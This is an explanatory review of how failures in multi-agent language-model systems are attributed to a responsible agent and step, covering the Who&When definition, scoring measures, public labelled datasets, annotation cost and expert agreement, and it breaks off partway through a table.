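# Labelled data for evaluating fault attribution in multi-agent AI systems, and the case for synthetic failure logs

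## What is fault attribution, and what does a labelled failure log contain?

Fault attribution, also called failure attribution or error attribution, is the task of finding out which agent, and which of its actions, caused a multi-agent AI system to fail. In such a system, several agents work on one task by exchanging messages and using tools. Each agent is a large language model with its own role, such as searching the web or writing code. Developers still do much of the attribution themselves by reading the record of a failed run, and several research groups are trying to automate this. They can test their programs only on runs where someone has already established the cause of the failure, and few such runs are public because experts have to label them by hand.

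A log, which many papers call a trajectory or trace, is the record of a run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, defines it as a time-ordered sequence in which each entry pairs the active agent with what it did. Each entry is a step, normally one agent's turn, and may hold a message, a tool call or the result the tool returned. A failure log is the log of a run that failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first dataset built for fault attribution, Who&When, along with the definition that most later work has adopted. The dataset has 184 failure logs from 127 systems, some put together by an algorithm and others designed by people. The logs average 9 steps for the algorithm-built systems and 29 for the ones people designed, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated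 Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the outcome is not enough

Developers can often tell that a run failed by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the finished code against tests. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) points out that a pass or fail result does not identify the faulty step. Conventional programs often throw an exception at the point where they break, whereas an agent can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes early bad decisions whose consequences become visible only many steps later.

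*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms on which users assemble agents from ready-made nodes. In 32% of the failures, the node that caused the problem was not the node where it appeared, and in more than 10%, the distance between the two exceeded 40% of the workflow's length. In one case, a user received a travel plan that broke the stated time limit. The user traced the plan back through seven dependencies between nodes and found that a planning agent had ignored travel time when it split up the task. The problem was fixed by changing that agent's prompt, not the node that presented the plan.

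A correct diagnosis also measurably improves repair. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) passed the output of their attribution method to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own pipeline.

### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several blemishes, most of them harmless, so a label needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule in Who&When is counterfactual. Write τ for the log and Z(τ) for its outcome, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. The intervention replaces that one action with a correct one, keeps everything before step t as it was, and lets the run continue from there. Call the resulting log τ(i,t). An indicator Δ then marks the mistakes that mattered:

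Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

Every pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 is a mistake whose correction, alone, would have rescued the run. There can be more than one. Collect them in a set C(τ), and the decisive error is the earliest:

decisive error = the pair (i,t) in C(τ) with the smallest t.

The project page for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gives the definition in words, as "the earliest mistake whose correction would change failure into success."

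The corrected run is usually hypothetical. Someone who labels a log by reading it has to imagine what the other agents would have done after the correction, and agents built on language models do not always do the same thing when rerun from the same point.

The rule also works only if the correction stays local. An all-knowing editor could replace the very first action with the finished answer, and then every failure on record would have its decisive error at the first step. Deng and colleagues avoid this by considering only steps that are themselves erroneous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, who have a language model propose the corrections, ask for a minimal change that repairs the local error without revealing the complete solution. (Their outcome symbol runs the other way, with 1 for success. The printed condition for a decisive error nevertheless keeps the 1 and the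 0 in the Who&When order, although the algorithm further on has them right.)

### An eight-step example

In an invented example, a user asks a system of three agents, Searcher, Calculator and Checker, how many weeks an exhibition was open to the public. It opened on 10 March and closed on 30 June, 112 days later, so the right answer is 16 weeks. The log of the run follows.

| Step | Agent | Entry |
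|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Searches the web for the exhibition and gets a link to the museum's page |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the page, which lists a press preview on 3 March, a public opening on 10 March and a closing date of 30 June |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports 3 March as the opening date |
| 4 | Searcher | Reports 30 June as the closing date |
| 5 | Calculator | Counts 119 days from 3 March to 30 June |
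| 6 | Calculator | Divides by seven and gets 17 weeks |
| 7 | Checker | Repeats the arithmetic, finds no slip and approves the result |
| 8 | Checker | Submits 17 weeks as the final answer |

The label for this log gives the agent as Searcher, the step as 3, and the reason as Searcher mistaking the date of the press preview for the date of the public opening. Who&When labels have these three parts: an agent, a step and a written explanation. Ma and colleagues add the type of root cause and a repair strategy, and store the workflow's configuration with the log. Labels in Aegis, one of three datasets that Xu and Gao examine, contain only the set of agents at fault, with no step.

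The definition leads to step 3 as follows. The run failed, so Z(τ) = 1. If 10 March replaces 3 March at step 3 and the run continues, Calculator counts 112 days and gets 16 weeks, Checker approves, and the outcome becomes 0, so Δ(Searcher,3) = 1. Steps 1, 2 and 4 contain no mistake to correct. Strictly, steps 5 and 6 don't either, because Calculator did correct arithmetic on the date it received. At step 7, however, a more careful Checker would have gone back to the museum's page, seen the two dates in March and corrected the answer, so Δ(Checker,7) = 1 as well. C(τ) therefore contains two pairs, and the rule picks the earlier one, (Searcher,3).

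The symptom is at step 8, where the user sees a wrong number. The first wrong number appears at step 5, although the agent there calculated correctly. Step 3 looks sound when read alone because 3 March is a real date from the right page. The mistake can be seen only by comparing step 3 with step 2 and with the user's question. Xu and Gao call this comparison a cross-step check.

Deng and colleagues work through a real log from Who&When that follows much the same pattern, but with a different agent at fault. An agent called WebSurfer retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent, Assistant, uses the table to work out which films appear in two top-ten lists, and step 19 gives the answer as five films. The correct answer is six. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but Assistant left it out and counted the film just below it. The label is step 16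 because the search was sound and Assistant made the mistake when using its result, though nobody could distinguish this case from the previous one by the final answer alone.

Not all researchers accept the rule of the earliest correctable mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the first one after which every feasible continuation fails. In the exhibition log, that step comes later than step 3, because Checker could still have caught the wrong date.

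### Scoring a judge

The language model or trained classifier that reads a log and attributes the fault is the judge. Three measures compare its answers with the labels:

- Agent-level accuracy is the share of logs for which the judge names the labelled agent.
- Step-level accuracy is the share for which it names exactly the labelled step.
- Step-level accuracy with tolerance k also accepts near misses: if p is the predicted step and t the labelled one, the prediction counts as correct when |p − t| ≤ k.

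Where a dataset accepts several answers for one log, Deng and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest accepted step.

Suppose that two judges read the exhibition log. One blames Searcher at step 4, the other Calculator at step 5.

| Prediction | Agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, step 4 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Calculator, step 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
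| Accuracy over both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The same two answers can receive anything from zero to full marks, depending on the measure. The widest tolerance, k = 3, is too generous for a log this short. It accepts every answer from step 1 to step 6, so a judge that picked a step at random would be right 75% of the time. It also gives credit to a prediction that blames the wrong agent. In a 29-step log, the same tolerance accepts at most seven steps, so the score is more informative.

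Zheng and colleagues point out another reason agent-level accuracy is coarse. An agent may act many times in one run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. Searcher takes four of the eight steps here. A judge that picked a step at random and blamed whoever acted there would find the right agent half the time and the right step one time in eight.

Who&When counts steps from 0, so the decisive error above would be step 2 in its files. A judge that found the right step but counted from 1 would be marked wrong under exact matching and correct under a tolerance of one step. Deng and colleagues convert all predictions to the official numbering before scoring them.

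Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a judge to find the decisive error in a log, and later papers use them as baselines. In the all-at-once method, the judge receives the whole log and names the agent and the step in a single answer. In the step-by-step method, it reads the entries in order, decides after each one whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stops once it decides that it has. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

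With the models of early 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues reached at best 53.5% agent-level and 14.2% step-level accuracy. Newer models do better, and which method wins still depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues ran all three on the full 184 logs with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
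| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

The all-at-once method is the least accurate at naming the exact step but the best on every other measure. In more than a quarter of the logs, it named a step directly next to the labelled one, which may be good enough for a developer who will open the log there anyway. Agent and step scores can also move in opposite directions. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Opus 5, it found the right agent more often in logs from hand-designed systems than in the shorter, algorithm-generated ones (82% against 67%), but the right step less often (36% against 51%).

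### What the labels are for, and where the failures come from

These scores all come from using labels for testing, but labels can also be used for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on more than 2,000 labelled logs, with a reward that depended on naming the right agent and the right step. The resulting judge, AgenTracer-8B, beat much larger general-purpose models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 percentage points on Who&When. Training on this scale takes many more logs than Who&When contains, which is one reason for the interest in logs that nobody has to label by hand.

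The failures in Who&When are natural, meaning that the agents produced them on their own and people looked for the cause afterwards. To make an injected failure, someone takes a run that would have succeeded, introduces an error at a chosen step, lets the run continue, and keeps the log if the run fails. The exhibition log could be of either kind. Searcher may have misread the page, or it may have reported 10 March and a dataset maker changed the date to 3 March before letting the other agents continue. The eight entries and the label could be identical in both cases, but the label on a natural failure is a conclusion that someone drew from the log, while the label on an injected failure is a record of what the maker did.

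Injecting errors into successful runs makes large datasets possible. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the opening of a successful run and then introducing an error. The training set for AgenTracer-8B combines natural and injected failures. For runs that had failed naturally, a model proposed corrections one step at a time until one made the run succeed. To create the injected failures, a program corrupted randomly chosen steps in each successful run until it failed.

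## How many human-labelled failures are public, and why so few?

Several research groups have published human-labelled logs since Who&When, most of them in 2026. The table below lists ten datasets, including Who&When, with 4,671 runs in total. It also lists the human-labelled part of an eleventh, MAST. In three of the datasets (Who&When, TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench), which contain 1,544 logs in total, the labels identify both a responsible agent and a single step. According to *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), labelled failures with explicit root causes are "extremely scarce" and often come from a narrow range of tasks.

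*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks every error found in 148 runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, for which three hired experts judged every step of 289 logs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TELBench, built from runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest dataset with one labelled step per log, and its comparison of datasets is the source for the rows on RootSE and Failure as a Process. The rows on AgentErrorBench and CUAErrorBench come from a comparison in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), and a dash marks what that comparison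 leaves out.

| Dataset | Size | Systems | What the labels contain | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 failures | 126 teams generated by CaptainAgent; Magentic-One | One agent, one step, an explanation | 3 experts on AI agents |
| TRAIL (2025) | 148 runs, 841 errors | A manager with a search agent; a single coding agent | Every error, with place, type and impact | 4 people with experience in debugging logs |
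| MAST, human part (2025) | 21 runs | Several multi-agent frameworks | Types of failure, no step | 3 experts per run |
| AgentErrorBench (2025) | 200 runs | – | – | People |
| MP-Bench (2026) | 289 failures | 120 teams generated by CaptainAgent; Magentic-One | A verdict on every step, a reason, a better action | 3 hired experts |
| TraceElephant (2026) | 220 failures | CaptainAgent; Magentic-One; SWE-Agent | One component, and the step that made failure inevitable | 3 developers of multi-agent systems |
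| CUAErrorBench (2026) | 204 runs | – | – | People |
| RootSE (2026) | 102 failures | Coding agents | The earliest decisive error | People |
| Failure as a Process (2026) | 1,184 runs | Command-line coding agents | Three different steps, and the type of error | People |
| LongRCA Bench (2026) | 1,140 failures | Agent workflows on five sets of tasks | One role, one step, an explanation | 22 students; 2 experts settled disagreements |
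| TELBench (2026) | 1,000 runs | Two frameworks for web research | Every harmful stretch of the run | 7 experts, checking suggestions from models |

The public logs are less varied than the number of datasets suggests. Who&When, MP-Bench and TraceElephant contain 693 logs between them, and all but 44 come from either CaptainAgent, an algorithm that assembles a new team of agents for each question, or Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents designed by people. The questions behind those logs come from two collections, GAIA and AssistantBench. LongRCA Bench differs from these datasets, but 685 of its 1,140 failures come from trip-planning tasks.

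### Why papers give different counts

Who&When's "127 systems" are the 126 teams that CaptainAgent generated, one per log, plus Magentic-One, which produced the other 58 logs. Zhao and colleagues use only the CaptainAgent logs because the Magentic-One logs differ too much in format and typical length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a mean of 22.2 recorded steps per Who&When log, whereas *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper that introduced TraceElephant, gives a mean of 15.7 language-model calls. Magentic-One logs can have many more steps than calls because they split the choice of the next speaker into several entries.

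The figures for MAST are further apart, because they refer to different stages of the same project:

- Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks to draw up the list of failure types. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the study at this stage, as five frameworks and 150 tasks.
- Three experts each labelled 21 traces while testing whether people could apply the list consistently. Cemri and colleagues released these separately as the human-labelled set.
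- The paper's breakdown of the data marks 210 traces, 30 from each of seven frameworks, as having human labels for failure types. This is probably where the "200+ traces" in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) come from.
- The full dataset has 1,642 traces, and its released labels come from OpenAI's model o1. In, Kim and colleagues round this to 1,600 and call the method "hybrid", while Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 traces, also with labels from o1.

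Citing 1,642 as the number of human-labelled failures therefore overstates it by a factor of nearly eight, or by a factor of 78 if only the separately released set counts. The public file for that set has 19 traces instead of 21, and the experts were still revising the list of failure types as they worked, so the same code may stand for different failure types in different rounds. Not every MAST trace is a failure, either, since the seven frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

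TRAIL reports 148 traces and 841 errors, but the counts for the two halves in its appendix add up to 149 traces and 835 errors.

### Why the sets cannot simply be pooled

In the exhibition log, Searcher reports the wrong opening date at step 3 and Checker approves the result at step 7. This log would get quite different labels depending on the dataset's rules.

| Dataset | Label for the exhibition log |
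|---|---|
| Who&When, LongRCA Bench | Searcher, step 3 |
| TraceElephant | Checker, step 7, provided that verifying the date was Checker's job |
| MP-Bench | A ranking of steps, with step 3 above step 7 if more experts mark it |
| TRAIL | Step 3 as a misread tool result, along with any other errors |
| TELBench | Every stretch that introduces the wrong date, relies on it or submits the result |
| MAST | A failure of verification, with no step |

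TraceElephant assigns the fault to a different agent because it treats a run as recoverable until the agent responsible for catching the mistake fails to catch it. A judge trained on Who&When would learn to name Searcher and would be scored wrong on TraceElephant, even though its analysis of the run was correct.

Some labels can be converted from one type to another. TELBench's labels yield the first harmful stretch of a run, and discarding the steps in Who&When leaves agent-level labels. But deriving the decisive error from a list of all errors requires deciding which correction would have made the run succeed, which is the hard part of the original labelling. Some runs with harmful errors succeeded without any correction. Wang and colleagues found such errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

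LongRCA Bench and TELBench also divide runs into different units. In one LongRCA Bench log, a travel agent treats nightly prices as the price of two nights. The mistake occurs in a single output, which the log divides into five steps, 73 to 77, because the agent recorded five candidate properties. TELBench merges searches, retries and evidence gathering into one stretch if they serve the same local goal. Its runs average about 12 stretches, against 156 steps in LongRCA Bench, but because the units differ, these counts don't show that its runs are thirteen times shorter.

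Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Annotrace* that every study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labelling tool, and that the labels are usually tied to one purpose and one log format. Their program of the same name reads six formats and turns each run into an ordered list of steps. On 40 multi-agent runs, it recovered all 235 units that an earlier team had marked out by hand. A shared format lets two teams label the same step, but they still have to agree on what to look for.

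### How long it takes to label a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe how annotators labelled the failures in Who&When. An annotator reads the question and the log, follows each agent's reasoning, and decides whether each action was right or misled the other agents. If an agent used a browser, the annotator goes through the browsing history and visits each website, because the log may show only that the agent failed to find a fact, not whether the fact was missing from the site or the agent overlooked it. The annotator then picks the decisive error, writes down the reason, and notes whether there is any doubt.

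In the second of three rounds, the three experts discussed every label that one of them had marked as uncertain (15% to 30%, depending on the person) until all three agreed. In the third, each checked another's work. The experts spent 84.3 hours in total (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours each), or about 27 minutes per log.

Other teams report similar or larger amounts of work.

| Dataset | Reported work | Human time per log |
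|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 84.3 hours for 184 logs | About 27 minutes |
| MP-Bench | About 346 hours for 289 logs, each labelled three times | About 72 minutes |
| TRAIL | 30 to 40 minutes of labelling, then four checks of 20 minutes | 110 to 120 minutes |
| MAST, first reading | Over 20 hours from each of six experts for 150 traces | At least 48 minutes |
| TELBench | Over 300 hours from each of seven experts for 2,790 runs | At least 45 minutes |

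MP-Bench's figures are the most useful for planning because In, Kim and colleagues separate long logs from short ones. One annotator needed about 31 minutes for a Magentic-One log, with 33 steps on average, and about 14 minutes for a CaptainAgent log, with 8 steps. Those times include writing a reason and a better action for every step the annotator marked as a cause of the failure. TRAIL's estimate is high even though its annotators never looked outside the log. Deshpande and colleagues note that checking websites would have taken longer.

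Labelling TELBench took a long time even with help from language models. Two models first proposed possible errors in each run, with reasons and references to the evidence, and two experts then examined the proposals. The experts still had to read the whole run, and the work took more than 2,100 hours in total for the 2,790 runs from which the final 1,000 were chosen. The models' suggestions may have made the labels more complete.

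At MP-Bench's rate, labelling 10,000 logs three times each would take about 12,000 hours, or six people working full time for a year. At Who&When's rate, which already includes some checking by a second person, it would take nearly 14,000 hours. At an assumed 50 dollars an hour for experts (In, Kim and colleagues do not publish their pay rates), the work would cost about 600,000 dollars at MP-Bench's rate. By comparison, Who&When Pro already has more than 12,000 injected failures.

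Longer logs would take even more time. In MP-Bench, a log of 33 steps took 17 minutes longer to read than one of 8 steps. If reading time kept rising at that rate, one annotator would need almost two hours for a log of 156 steps, the average in LongRCA Bench, and the 10,000 logs would take more than 57,000 hours. These estimates are rough because the two datasets define steps differently.

### The logs that annotators leave out

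The effort of labelling also affects which failures get into a dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran Magentic-One on a random sample of 30 GAIA questions and left out the rest because the long logs were too complex to label. Among later datasets, TraceElephant has 74 Magentic-One failures on GAIA, and LongRCA Bench was designed to collect long runs.

In LongRCA Bench, half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive error, and 28.4% continue for more than 100. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students labelled the logs, using neutral summaries from a language model to navigate them. Most logs had only one annotator at first. When several students labelled the same log, they often disagreed about which step was decisive, and two experts resolved the disagreements by checking the original run.

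These logs are much harder for judges as well. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When logs but in only 2.8% to 13.2% of LongRCA Bench logs. The best of the five named the right agent in 27.5% of LongRCA Bench logs, below the 40.3% that a program would get by always naming the agent most often at fault in each set of tasks. The team's own method, RCTA, first picks out suspicious steps and then checks whether the error was already in the instructions the agent had received. It found the exact step in 24.1% of logs and the right agent in 51.1%.

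Length is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison can't show how much it matters because the two datasets also contain different tasks and systems. Within LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest fifth of the logs, though the mix of tasks also changes with length.

Teams also discard failures whose cause remains unclear. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 logs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Wang and colleagues found 1,890 runs with at least one harmful error and kept 1,000. Among other criteria, the evidence had to appear in the log and the error had to have clear boundaries. This filtering is sensible for a test with right and wrong answers, but it means developers will meet failures that are harder to diagnose than those in the datasets.

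### Logs without the agents' inputs

Even a patient annotator may lack the information needed to assign fault. Who&When records each agent's output but not its complete input, which includes its instructions, the part of the conversation it received, and anything the system inserted. Suppose Calculator in the exhibition example had used the wrong date although Searcher reported the right one. Without Calculator's input, an annotator could not tell whether Calculator ignored Searcher's message or never received it.

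*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone. The labels on those failures, about 39 of the 184 logs, may be little better than informed guesses. An independent check would be useful, because the figure comes from a team with a competing dataset.

TraceElephant fills this gap with a small program that sits between the agents and the language model. It forwards each request to the model, returns the response to the agent, and saves a copy of both, so the agents' code doesn't have to change. TraceElephant collected 380 runs this way, and 220 of them failed. Each log also comes with the agents' configuration and a working copy of the system.

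To measure how much the extra information helped, the team gave a judge based on GPT-4o the complete logs and then the same logs with parts removed. The judge could open individual steps as needed.

| What the judge received | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

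The paper's headline improvement of "up to 76%" is a relative gain. Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. This comparison is stronger evidence than one between two datasets, because every row uses the same failures and labels. With outputs alone, a simpler judge that read the whole log at once scored 51% on agents and 16% on steps, close to what the same model achieves on Who&When. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore be due to the logs. A newer model might be better at guessing the missing inputs, but it couldn't recover information that left no trace in the outputs.

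The task was hard even with complete logs, especially when the error came early. For Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early mistakes in planning often become visible only after later steps have failed. Using the working copies of the systems raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. A second judge proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the system from each with a hint that steered the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps.

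Most existing logs can't be repaired. The team restored the inputs for one Who&When case by rerunning the original system, but a new run may go differently, and then the old label no longer applies. Researchers who want complete logs have to record the inputs from the start.

### Privacy

Companies that run agents for customers must have many more failures than any research group, yet the public datasets rely almost entirely on benchmark tasks. Privacy is a likely reason, although the evidence is indirect. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* warns that complete logs can contain users' instructions, intermediate reasoning and details of tool calls, so they may expose private information or a company's proprietary methods.

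TraceElephant took precautions even though it involved no real users. It ran the agents on public tasks in an isolated browser with no personal profile or cookies. It then filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers automatically, and checked each log by hand before release. A company would have to do all this with real customers' data, where a single missed name could do harm.

The paper also suggests replacing sensitive inputs or outputs with redacted or scrambled versions. But a log made safe to publish in this way may no longer show why the run failed, because the inputs a company would most want to hide are the same ones whose removal lowered the judge's step accuracy by 11 percentage points.

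### Ageing

The labels also become less useful as models improve. The CaptainAgent teams in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, from 2024. TRAIL's agents used o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and some of the MAST traces come from CodeLlama-7b, an even older model. Developers now use models several generations newer, which attempt longer tasks and no longer make some of the labelled mistakes.

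Changing the model can change the kinds of failure as well as the number. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions and compared the first harmful error in each run. GPT-5's most prominent errors involved evidence, such as claims that the sources did not support. Gemini more often made errors with the question's constraints, and Claude's errors were more evenly divided between the two types. A judge that does well on failures from one model may therefore do worse on those from another, although nobody has yet measured how quickly a labelled dataset becomes less useful as models change.

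Logs also become harder to check and reproduce over time. Websites change, so an annotator checking a label from 2025 may no longer see the page that the agent saw. A working copy of a multi-agent system is of limited use once the provider withdraws its language model. Repeating Who&When with current agents would take about 84 hours of expert time. A research group can manage that every year or two, but few could spend another 12,000 hours to replace a set of 10,000 logs.

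## How far do experts agree on who was at fault?

An expert's label is dependable only if most other experts would choose it when given the same log and instructions. Checking this means having several experts label the same logs separately, which multiplies the hours of work.

For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues first gave each log to only one of their three experts. The experts voted on one another's labels only where the annotator had been uncertain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, a study of automatic debugging, put the average initial disagreement at about 20%. There is no measure of independent agreement on the labels that annotators felt sure of, because the expert who later checked them could already see the answer.

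In a fuller test, reported in *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators, trained on the same examples, separately label all 536 failures in the SymFail dataset. For each failure, the annotators chose the earliest node (an agent's action, a tool call or a result) containing an error that led to the failure and that a developer could act on. Two other studies report agreement on coarser questions. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, asked whether the agent, the surrounding system or both were responsible. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement on whether an agent had completed its task.

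Alpha and kappa in the table measure agreement, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Dataset or study | What the annotators decided | Agreement before any discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One agent, one step | About 80%, on uncertain labels only |
| TraceElephant | One component, one step | Alpha 0.72 for components, 0.64 for steps |
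| SymFail | One node | All three agree on 73.9% of logs, at least two on 95.9% |
| MP-Bench | Every step that caused the failure | All three agree on 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |
| Li and colleagues | Agent, system or both | Kappa 0.71 for reports from GitHub, 0.79 for published papers |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the run completed the task | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |

Experts seem to agree more readily that a run failed than on where it went wrong, though the logs and questions differ too much for a strict ranking. Agreement also depends heavily on preparation. In a pilot, Li and colleagues obtained a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases between categories. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators who classified the failures of single language models reached 88.2% agreement after meeting to align their definitions.

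### How to read an alpha of 0.64

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the share of pairs of labels for the same log that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if all the labels were shuffled among the logs.

Suppose two experts label ten failures of the exhibition system. Both blame Searcher in six logs, Calculator in one and Checker in one. In the other two, one blames Calculator and the other blames Checker. They disagree on two of the ten logs, so D_o = 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 12 are Searcher, four are Calculator and four are Checker, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 0.59. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.59, or 0.66.

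Now suppose both experts blame Searcher in eight logs, and in each of the other two, one blames Searcher and the other blames Calculator. They still agree on 80% of the logs, but 18 of the 20 labels are now Searcher, so D_e falls to 0.19 and alpha is −0.06. If one agent causes most failures, experts can agree often without showing that they can recognise the exceptions.

By a common rule of thumb, labels are reliable if their alpha is at least 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.667. The alpha for TraceElephant's component labels falls between these thresholds, and the alpha for its step labels falls just below the lower one.

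The figure for steps is hard to interpret because step 3 in one log has nothing in common with step 3 in another. For this reason, Luan and colleagues report only how often annotators chose the same node. If the TraceElephant team counted any two different step numbers as a full disagreement, D_e is close to 1, and an alpha of 0.64 means that two experts chose the same step about two times in three. If the team instead used a version of alpha that gives credit for near misses, exact agreement may have been lower. It is also unclear how many logs the figures cover. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the team divided the logs evenly among three annotators in the first round, so that round alone would leave no log with two labels to compare.

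### Why agreement after discussion proves little

TraceElephant's annotators discussed the labels until they all agreed, so the final labels were bound to be unanimous. They would have been unanimous even if one forceful expert had persuaded the others every time.

Discussion may well improve the labels, for example when one person points out a line that the others missed. But a measure of reliability should predict what other experts would choose, and three people who have persuaded one another no longer provide three separate opinions. A proper test would have a second team repeat the whole procedure without seeing the first team's labels, and then compare the two teams' labels.

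SymFail gives a hint of what such a test might find. A fourth annotator reviewed each log along with the three original labels and could overrule all of them. Each full label gives the node and the types of error. The fourth annotator's label matched none of the three originals in 100 of the 536 logs. Even where all three annotators had separately submitted identical labels, the fourth's differed in 23 of 210 cases. Many of the changes concerned the types of error rather than the node.

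### A second look at Who&When

Ma, Zhang and colleagues provided something close to a second opinion on Who&When. They reread 29 of its logs, all from Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions, and compared their own notes with the published labels. They judged 14 of the 29 labels uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In 7 logs, they found no clear error at the labelled step.
- In 9 logs, the system had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own possible decisive error.
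- In 5 logs, the agent that gave an instruction and the agent that carried it out could both be at fault.

One log combines the last two problems. The task was to find a NASA astronomy picture from August 2015. In the first attempt, WebSurfer scrolled through the archive but did not go straight to the bottom as instructed, and the published label places the fault at this step. In the second attempt, Orchestrator, which directs the other agents, told WebSurfer to click on a year that the page's calendar did not offer. WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. After two more attempts, the run ended at step 92 because a content filter blocked a call to the language model.

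The notes record blocked calls of this kind in 12 of the 29 logs, and in 5 of those the blocked call is the labelled error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues count those five labels as certain, presumably because the run stopped there. But the named agent had no control over the filter, so a developer who tried to improve that agent would be working on the wrong component.

Judges also matched the uncertain labels less often. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 24% of the uncertain cases and 44% of the others, while GPT-5 found it in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others. A sentence in the appendix describes the gap as running the other way, but the main text gives explicit figures. The percentages are rough because the two groups contain only 14 and 15 logs. The uncertain logs may also be harder to judge, so the gap doesn't prove that their labels are wrong.

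There are other reasons to be cautious about the re-annotation. The re-annotators knew the published labels. Their own method, which tests a suspected error by changing it and rerunning the system, also looks more attractive if labels made by reading logs are unreliable. They looked only at long logs from one system, and the shorter CaptainAgent logs, which make up most of Who&When, may have better labels.

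Some of the uncertainty probably comes from the instructions. Annotators first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to pick one. This procedure can miss the decisive error even when everyone follows it. If Searcher had begun the exhibition run with a clumsy but harmless search, the label would have been step 1, although correcting that search would not have changed the outcome.

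### What happens after the correction?

Careful annotators can also disagree because they interpret "decisive error" differently. The label depends on what the other agents are assumed to do after the correction. In the formal definition behind Who&When, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness." In AgenTracer's definition, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replace one action and simulate all later steps again, so the agents may repeat earlier mistakes or make new ones.

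The difference appears when the exhibition log contains a second mistake. Searcher reports 3 March instead of 10 March, as before. At step 6, Calculator divides 119 days by seven, gets 17, and adds a week by mistake. Checker approves the answer of 18 weeks without looking at it, although the right answer is still 16.

| Step corrected | Later actions made correct | Later steps rerun, Calculator adds a week again | Later steps rerun, Calculator doesn't |
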